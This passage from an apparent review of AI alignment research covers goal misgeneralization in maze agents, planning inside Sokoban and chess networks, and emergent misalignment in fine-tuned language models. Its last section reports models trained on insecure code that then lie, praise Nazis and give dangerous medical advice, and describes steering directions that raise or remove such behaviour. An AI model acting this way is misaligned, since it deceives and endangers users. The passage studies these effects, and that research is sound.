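Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, rather than on the networks they had trained. The results, given earlier, show that the test can detect goal misgeneralization when behaviour is clear-cut, but they don't show that the CoinRun agent or the mouse would pass it.

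Passing would not show that an agent fits the factored model either. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without search. The simplest way to predict the network is to suppose that it wants to win, although it only reacts to the position on the board. Many heuristics could likewise combine to produce behaviour that a goal predicts well. A rule based on one square also represents the bundled model very poorly, since it can't include even a pull towards cheese on the far side of a maze.

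The original version of the test allows a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) that the agent switches to another goal at step *t*, so an agent that switches occasionally still counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left this out and assumed one goal for each path, so their version would poorly fit a mouse that set off for the corner and then turned aside for cheese.

### What sends the mouse to the cheese

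Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the mouse. In the first, the cheese was always in the top-right square. In the second, it was somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block, and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the fifth version, a network with 3.5 million weights. Turner took up this project partly to make shard theory more exact.

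The first two versions ignored cheese that lay well away from the corner, but the fifth often went to it. Mini and colleagues ran the fifth version in 10,000 new mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. They then tried to predict from the layout which way the mouse would go.

Three distances helped predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of the mazes. A formula that used the three distances was right in 82.4%, which removes more than a third of the errors. The same network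 therefore pursues different goals in different mazes, and the goal it pursues depends largely on the maze.

A planner could produce much of this pattern. If it valued both the cheese and the corner and discounted each by its distance, it would go for nearby cheese and skip distant cheese. But its choice would also depend on the distance to the corner. The number of steps from the fork to the corner, used alone, predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing "cheese". This is some evidence against a planner, although the distance could affect the probability of each choice without changing which is more likely.

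The straight-line distance to the cheese is a better test of the two models. Cheese on the other side of a wall may be two squares away but thirty steps away by the only open route. For a planner that knows the maze, only the steps matter. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance helped to predict the mouse's choice even when their formula included the number of steps. They concluded that the mouse's pursuit of cheese is contextually activated by how visually close the cheese is.

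The evidence that straight-line distance affects the mouse's choice is weaker than it first appears. Straight-line distance and path length to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886 across mazes, so it is hard to separate their effects. Removing straight-line distance from the formula lowered its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Among the 13 versions of the mouse that did pursue distant cheese, straight-line distance had no effect in three and a slight effect in the wrong direction in one. A longer path made the cheese less attractive in all 13. Mini and colleagues are confident that path length influences the mouse but more cautious about straight-line distance.

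### Eleven channels that track the cheese

When a network processes a picture, each of its layers computes a large set of numbers, called activations. About halfway through the mouse's network, there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations whose positions correspond roughly to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese.

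To check whether the rest of the network uses the information in the 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze while the network was choosing a move. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The mouse often behaved as though the cheese were where it had been in the other maze.

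The channels probably carry more than the location of the cheese, because otherwise the second figure should have been close to zero. A further check, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave a smaller contrast. The replacements changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 channels chosen at random changed them by about 0.6% in both cases. Mini and colleagues expected a somewhat larger difference, though they note that an average over all squares hides large changes at the few squares where a choice matters.

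These channels are hard to reconcile with the crudest form of the bundled model, in which the mouse has a collection of movement habits, each with its own trigger. The network computes where the cheese is in a form that later layers can use in any maze, which is something like the shared knowledge of the factored model. But the information is spread over at least 11 channels, and the attraction to cheese that it supports competes with a separate attraction to the corner.

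### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next tried retargeting, which means changing what an agent pursues by altering its internal state, without retraining it. They set one activation in a cheese-tracking channel to 5.5, a large positive value, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

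The edit did not work everywhere. To map where it did, they removed the cheese and calculated, for each square, how readily the mouse would take the shortest path there. The measure is a geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* moves along the path:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the mean makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. These probabilities apply to each step, so the chance of walking a ten-step path without deviating is about 1.3% at 0.647 and about 2.6% at 0.695. The mouse may still arrive by a less direct route.

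Retargeting worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top-right corner. The edits still made the mouse more likely to go to distant squares, but they competed with its tendency to go to the corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that Mini and colleagues did not identify.

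It is unclear whether these edits change the mouse's goal, although the word "retargeting" suggests that they do. In the factored model, replacing the goal leaves the agent's picture of the world unchanged. Raising an activation in a cheese-tracking channel does something closer to the opposite, because the mouse still seeks cheese but its network now represents the cheese as being somewhere else. The result shows that a single skill of getting to cheese works for many locations, including some the mouse never trained on, but not that the same skill would work for a new kind of target, such as an exit.

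Another of their interventions has the same ambiguity. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations in a maze with cheese, subtracted those in the same maze without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector as the mouse ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined closely, the mouse then behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The simplest explanation is that the mouse could no longer see cheese at that spot, rather than that it had lost a desire for cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese.

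A similar vector for the corner comes closer to changing a motive. Mini and colleagues made it by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse more strongly towards the corner, although subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The two changes would probably have interfered with each other if a single setting determined the mouse's goal, so this result fits the idea that the two attractions are partly independent.

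A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarized in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, applied these methods to an agent with several targets. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it could reach a gem. In a maze with no locks, it could go straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time, apparently out of habit from training.

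Yet the habit was easy to redirect. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent the agent to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent still navigated competently. The network used the same channels for all the targets, and their level of activation indicated which target came next. The choice of target seems to be at least partly separate from the skill of getting there, as in the factored model. But the thesis examined mainly one state of one small network, and there was no way to predict which number would lead to which target. The larger changes may also put the network in a state that it would never reach on its own.

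### One score for every object

The mouse had two possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave their agents many more, to see whether the agents' preferences formed a consistent ranking. The targets were coloured shapes in small mazes: crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings, each in black, red or blue.

The researchers trained 12 agents to reach one object each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second target, one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. For a later part of the study, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

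To test an agent, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Each stage of training had rewarded only one object, so nothing required the agents to rank all 24 consistently.

Consistency here means that one score per object is enough to predict the choices:

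P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under this formula, odds multiply, so an agent that chooses A over B by three to one and B over C by two to one must choose A over C by six to one. The formula cannot describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across the 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding those in which the agent had hardly any preference.

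We would expect stable scores from an agent with a goal that ranks outcomes, but additive heuristics can produce them too. The mouse at the junction added up its attraction to each cue and converted the total into a probability. An agent that did this with colours and shapes would obey the formula above almost exactly. Stable scores are therefore evidence against a set of unrelated reflexes, which could easily have produced cycles, but not against heuristics that add up in this way.

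These results also don't show that an agent's preferences are the same in every situation. Brown and Young did not test whether distance or the layout of the maze affected the choices. They put the agent and the objects in random places, and for each pair of objects they recorded only how many episodes ended at each. An agent that goes to a diamond when it is close and otherwise goes to a cross would choose the diamond in a fairly steady share of episodes over 100 random mazes, so its score would be steady too. The fifth mouse could likewise have had a stable average preference for cheese even though its choice varied with the layout.

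### How earlier training shapes later preferences

Brown and Young found that an agent's goals depended heavily on its earlier training, not just on what its latest training rewarded. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Attractions to a feature of the first target usually survived the second stage of training, although the agent no longer needed them.

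Old attractions could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross became more attracted to red, but it stayed much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Since it already liked red, it needed to learn little about crosses. The same happened to the mouse at the junction when its cheese weight was already high enough for it to keep succeeding.

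Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent with 4.8 million weights by just ten hidden numbers, *w*. An object is a list of features, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else. The agent's attraction to the object is

v = φ · S*w*

and it reaches the object, rather than nothing, with probability 1/(1 + e^−v). The matrix S describes how easily the agent learns about each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The model then simulates training by adjusting *w* to increase the agent's success, with a parameter τ that limits how reliable the agent becomes. The adjustment stops when v reaches 1/τ. When the target is the only object, training changes the hidden numbers as follows:

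new *w* = old *w* + [(1/τ − φ · S*w*) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

The numerator is how far the new target falls short of being attractive enough, and the rest of the formula divides the increase among the features. Training makes the smallest change to *w* that closes this gap. Geometrically, this is a projection. The values of *w* that make the target exactly attractive enough form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it.

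In a simple case, all features are equally easy to learn and never confused, so S drops out of the formula. Let 1/τ be 2 and every attraction start at zero. If the agent trains on a red diamond, its total attraction to the red diamond is 2 too low, so red and diamond gain 1 each. If it then trains on a red cross, the attraction to red already supplies 1, so the total is only 1 too low, and red and cross gain 0.5 each.

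| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Given a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent trained only on the red cross chooses the cross 73% of the time. The agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross chooses the diamond 62% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

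In the real agents, some features were much easier to learn than others. In the model, crosses had a strength of about 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. An agent trained on a red cross therefore learned more about crosses than about red, just as the mouse learned more about the visible corner than about the faint cheese. The model also allows for some confusion between features. For example, training on diamonds made agents somewhat more inclined to pursue circles, which they had never seen.

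The model used one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents and identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs. The figure was 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When they fitted the parameters only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than chance.

The order of training mattered less than the table might suggest. A version of the model that left out the order fitted nearly as well, with an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151 for the full model. A version that used only the last stage did much worse, at 0.204. So an agent's preferences depend heavily on everything it has trained on, and order matters mainly when two targets share a feature.

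This training history fits the bundled model. Each stage added attractions to whatever features were present and left most of the earlier ones in place, rather than replacing one goal with another. But the agents used the same maze-solving ability whatever they were heading for, including objects of a colour they had never seen. They resemble the agents in the weaker reading of shard theory, where reinforcement builds separate attractions but the skills that serve them are shared.

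### How much depends on chance

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets. They did not draw conclusions from single agents, which would have been risky because agents with the same training can end up with different preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why Langosco's maze agent had chosen the yellow gem over the red line. Langosco's agent seemed to value colour more than shape.

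Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and generated the mazes. Each network received images as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. After training, most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

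An agent that had learned to spot the target in the green grid would go for the green line and appear to care about shape, while one that had learned to use the red grid would go for the gem and appear to care about colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of grid was arbitrary and explained much, but not all, of the variation between agents. In the original experiment, the line was also so thin that it vanished about half the time when the program shrank the picture for the network, while the gem vanished about a fifth of the time.

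"Yellow" and "line" were thus the experimenters' descriptions of the target, and they may not match what an agent had learned to seek. The same caution applies to the attractions to particular colours and shapes that Brown and Young report. Their main findings are averages over dozens of agents, so chance affects them less than it affects the preferences of any one agent.

### How the choice of training mazes changes the outcome

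Whether a mouse seeks the cheese or the corner also depends on how often training separates the two. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. The mouse needed more variety, and kept relying on location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large block of squares.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such mazes may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the maximum reward in any maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.01, a loss so small that ordinary training may never correct it.

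Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead select mazes by regret, the difference between the best score possible in a maze and the score the agent gets. An automatic selector keeps sending the agent back to mazes where its regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are the mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't go badly wrong in any of the available mazes, whatever mixture of them it later meets.

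In their version of the corner maze, ordinary training produced a mouse that reliably sought cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. These methods were less dependable in a game with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved, and when chests were scarce the agent rarely got a high score by luck.

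Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual mice in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. With weaker training methods or fewer varied mazes, a mouse found the cheese in some positions and missed it in others. As the training improved, it succeeded in more positions. A partially trained mouse could therefore seek cheese in one part of the maze and ignore it in another, rather than being only a cheese-seeker or only a corner-seeker.

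## Planning and heuristics found inside trained networks

The maze agents used one ability to reach many different objects, but it is unclear whether that ability included planning. The factored model needs a planner that compares courses of action before acting, whatever the goal. Researchers have looked for such a planner in networks that learned from reward alone, with no planner built in. Much of this work uses a puzzle game in which a player who doesn't think ahead gets stuck.

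### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

Most of the research concerns a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these channels several times before each move, mostly by combining numbers from neighbouring squares. Its training is model-free, so it starts with no model of the game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) rewarded the network with 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and deducted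 0.1 for every step.

The trained network behaves as if it plans. Making it wait six steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. It also sometimes walked the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these circles mostly served to gain time. Forcing the network to wait at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles, and a network that lost less reward for standing still learned to replace much of its circling with waiting.

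### Reading and rewriting the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside the network. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's memory at each square to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the player would next enter the square. Both kinds did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

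A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's memory. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. In the memory, they marked the short route as one the network would never use and the first step of the long route as one it would use. In most cases, the network filled in the rest of the long route and followed it.

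Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in difficult standard levels, changing which way the network planned to push a box from its current square. The edits worked about half the time. They often failed when the new push would trap a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

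In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels already held the plan, so probes were unnecessary. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the network will push a box right from there. Changing these channels directly worked better than editing through probes, especially for the player's movements.

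| Study | What the experimenters changed | How often behaviour followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The player's route | 90–99%, depending on the layer (28–34% for random edits) |
| Bush and colleagues | A box's route | 56–81% (4–32% for random edits) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | A box's next direction | 49% on average, 82.5% for the best of three directions |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | The player's next direction | 7% on average, 21% for the best of three |
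| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Box channels | 86% for any alternative move |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Player channels | 53% for any alternative move |

The 2025 study also erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing this from the 59 channels that held the plan cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. This is strong evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it.

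### How local rules build a plan

The path-channel study also partly explains how the network makes its plans. A simplified rule for the box-right channel, which leaves out turns and several details of the network, is

R(s) ← f( a·R(s−1) + b·R(s+1) + o(s) − c·D(s) )

R(s) is the number at square s, and s−1 and s+1 are the squares to its left and right. The term o(s) is the contribution of objects on the board, such as boxes, targets or walls. D(s) is the strength of any plan to push a box from s in another direction. The weights a, b and c are positive, and f keeps the result within limits.

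Suppose a row of five squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. At first, o(s) makes R high at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, since a push to the right from there would put a box on the target. At the next update, the a term extends the plan forward from square 1 to square 2, and the b term extends it backward from square 4 to square 3. The channel now contains a push to the right on every square from 1 to 4, which is a complete plan. A negative contribution from the target stops the plan from running past it.

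Other channels do the same for other directions. Connections between channels allow a route to turn, but they are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a route that has reached a dead end and erase it. In one large level, the network traced a route back from the target into a wall, erased the last part, and found the correct turning. When the experimenters made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network tried to plan a route through the wall.

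If two routes lead from the same box, the c term makes each weaken the other until one wins. The shorter route usually wins, but the network doesn't seem to compare lengths. The experimenters wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

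The network plans by combining local rules, each of which covers only part of the board. Some parts match the factored model's formula. The a and b terms encode the fact that pushing right moves a box one square right, which belongs in a world model, and o(s) marks the targets. But the network prefers short routes because they take less time to build. Unlike a conventional chess engine, it has no score, so an engineer could not make it prefer long routes by reversing one.

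Skill and goal are partly separable, though. The original network fails on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more because its plans fade with distance. Multiplying certain connection weights by 1.2, without retraining, let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25 while pursuing the same goal.

The studies disagree about whether the process counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it does, because the network drops infeasible routes and reassigns boxes when two are heading for the same target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that it does not, because they found no value assigned to each competing plan. The later work explains much of the disagreement. The network represents competing routes side by side, but it chooses between them by the strength of their activity, which is only a rough guide to the reward they would bring.

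### Whether the Sokoban planner would accept another goal

Bush and colleagues tested the planner in unfamiliar levels. It made sensible plans with five or six boxes, and it found a new route when a wall appeared across the old one. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched to that route in only some levels. It also planned routes for boxes in levels with no player, where nothing could move them. Bush and colleagues take these results as evidence of a general search for ways to connect boxes to targets. They also suggest that the presence of boxes and targets triggers the planning, whether or not the plan could be used.

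The goal in all these levels was still to get boxes onto targets, and none of the three studies gave the planner a new kind of goal. The path-channel study describes its network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. That description could be correct even if the network can reason towards only one kind of outcome.

In the closest attempt, Taufeeque and colleagues tried in 2024 to change which target would receive the next box. The edit worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best alternative. The network may have no replaceable record of its next target, but this failure is weak evidence that it can't be redirected, because the probe behind the edit was also poor at predicting the next target. Its accuracy score (F1) was 54 out of 100, compared with 86 for the direction of boxes. Edits to the player's movements also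 failed when they relied on a probe, and worked much more often once the researchers had found the right channels.

A better experiment would remove the signals that one real target normally sends to the path channels, create them at an ordinary floor square instead, and check whether the network brings a box there. This might well work, because the extension rules are the same wherever a route begins. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they redirected their maze network by creating false signs of cheese.

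Success would show that the planner can send a box anywhere, but not that it can pursue any goal. The experimenter could then try other kinds of goals, such as lining the boxes up along a wall in any order, or walking the player to a far corner without moving a box. A fully factored agent would do these things well as soon as it had the new goal. The Sokoban network might manage the walk, since it also plans routes for the player. It would probably fail to line up the boxes, because no known part of it represents a line of boxes as a goal.

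### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network with the search switched off. The network takes in one position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, so it did not learn from reward in the ordinary way. Any look-ahead inside it may therefore be a compressed copy of a planner that engineers built.

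Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They wanted to know whether the network uses information about the player's second move when it chooses the first.

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The experimenters changed a small detail of the position so that a different move became best, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

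They also found a component that passes information from the second move's landing square to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

These results show that the network looks ahead in some hard positions, but not that it compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives evidence that the network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's computation into interpretable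 pathways and also finds that it reasons in parallel.

The network can find the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%.

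Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play that grows stronger in the later layers. When they altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Making a network more aggressive may simply help with puzzles full of sacrifices, but the search that produces the training data strongly favoured the winning move in almost all of the 8,648 puzzles. The network's caution was therefore a mistake even by the standard of its training.

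When look-ahead in a chess network favors one move and a heuristic for safe play favors another, the heuristic can determine the choice, even if look-ahead has found a checkmate. This doesn't fit either model neatly. A factored agent with the goal of winning would have no reason to reject a checkmate it had found, and a collection of reflexes would not have found one by looking ahead.

None of these studies gave the Leela network a new aim. Reducing its caution changed how it played, but it still played to win. Its look-ahead might not serve another goal. Jenner and colleagues showed that it represents the *best* continuation, and a player who wanted to lose would need to consider quite different moves. The agent with a successor representation had a similar limitation at the fork.

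The closest thing to a test used a different network, which learned chess by imitating recorded moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and on Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns and the other wins by capturing them all. The network reliably made legal moves in unfamiliar positions, but it adapted its strategy only partly. Against human players online, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Horde changes the goal for one side, but it also produces positions unlike any in ordinary chess, so poor play there could result from either the new goal or the unfamiliar positions.

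A cleaner experiment would keep the pieces and movement rules of ordinary chess but reward the Leela network for losing all its pieces. The experimenters could freeze the layers that perform look-ahead, retrain only the part that selects a move, and compare the result with a network whose frozen layers had random weights. If the look-ahead is useful for any goal, the first network should learn the new game much faster than the second and should use its frozen layers to predict captures of its own pieces. If the frozen layers represent only moves that are good in ordinary chess, they would help the network recognize pieces and threats but not plan how to lose its pieces.

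### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

A network can also do well on a wide range of problems without a general procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to particular patterns in a problem and make particular answers more likely. One neuron, for example, increases the probability of the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it partly as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6.

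In an invented example, two such rules could together add 38 and 47. One activates when the first number is in the high thirties and the second is in the high forties, and makes every answer from 80 to 88 more likely. The other activates when the numbers end in 8 and 7, and makes every answer ending in 5 more likely. Only 85 is made more likely by both. Neither rule can add on its own, but enough such rules would give the right answer to most sums, and someone who saw only the answers might think the network had learned the method taught in school.

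Other networks do learn a compact algorithm. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found one in a network trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. So neither result shows what a network will learn in general.

Arithmetic involves no goal in the ordinary sense, but an experimenter could make a comparable change to the task by asking for sums without carrying, so that 38 and 47 make 75. In a network with a general procedure for addition, removing the carrying step would be enough. In the invented example, the rule about final digits would still be right, but the rule favouring 80 to 88 and many similar rules for other pairs of numbers would be wrong, and each would have to change separately.

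## Context-bound behaviour and broad traits in language models

A language model may do arithmetic with many narrow rules, but its motives may be broader. Researchers can test this by training a model on one narrow task and then asking it about something else. They usually use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If motives are local to contexts, as the bundled model suggests, fine-tuning on code should change how a model writes code but not its medical advice.

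### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code. In every example, the assistant supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

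*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. A second model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude gibberish.

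We would not expect this if the model's heuristics were purely local, because a heuristic that only a request for code can trigger should have no effect on how the model answers a question about gender roles.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Both groups learned to write insecure code, so that habit can't by itself explain the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

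The model's behaviour still depended on context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers reworded the questions to evoke coding. The paper suggests that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and adds tendencies tied to features of the training examples.

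An invented calculation shows how the two could arise together. Let the chance of a bad answer be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −5 + u + v_context

Here u is a shared tendency that adds to z in every context, and each v adds to z in only one. Both start at zero, so the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time. Suppose training on insecure code must raise z to 3 in coding, where the model then misbehaves 95% of the time, and does so with the smallest possible change, as in Brown and Young's model of the maze agents. The increase of 8 is split equally between u and v_code. In ordinary conversation z is now −1, and the model misbehaves 27% of the time, although the training included no ordinary conversation.

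### What spreads

Nobody has settled why the shared part changes so much. Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In the first, bad code written competently is evidence about the sort of author who would write it. The model already represents the kind of author whose text it is producing and uses that representation on every topic, so a change made for code applies everywhere. In the second, training alters whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

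To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response after each of two system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Since the response was identical, differences in the network's activity reflected the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated domains, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

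Removing those directions from the network's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing random directions throughout harmful fine-tuning had no effect.

This is good evidence that a shared representation carries the spread in that model. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the spread can be blocked without losing that behaviour too. In Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, the teaching version led to misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time and the plain version 1.8–5.2%, which reverses the original contrast.

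In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related representations in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting individual features raised misalignment in ordinary models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

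These edits resemble retargeting. The edits to the maze network mostly changed where the cheese appeared to be, whereas these change how a model behaves on many topics. This broad effect fits the factored model better than it fits a collection of local motives. But a persona is less specific than a goal, because recklessness doesn't rank outcomes, and a reckless doctor and a reckless investor pursue different things.

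How far a trait spreads also varies. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others. The rates roughly followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A purely local habit would give a slope β near 0, because learning it would not change the rate elsewhere. A trait that appeared equally everywhere would give β = 1 and α = 0.

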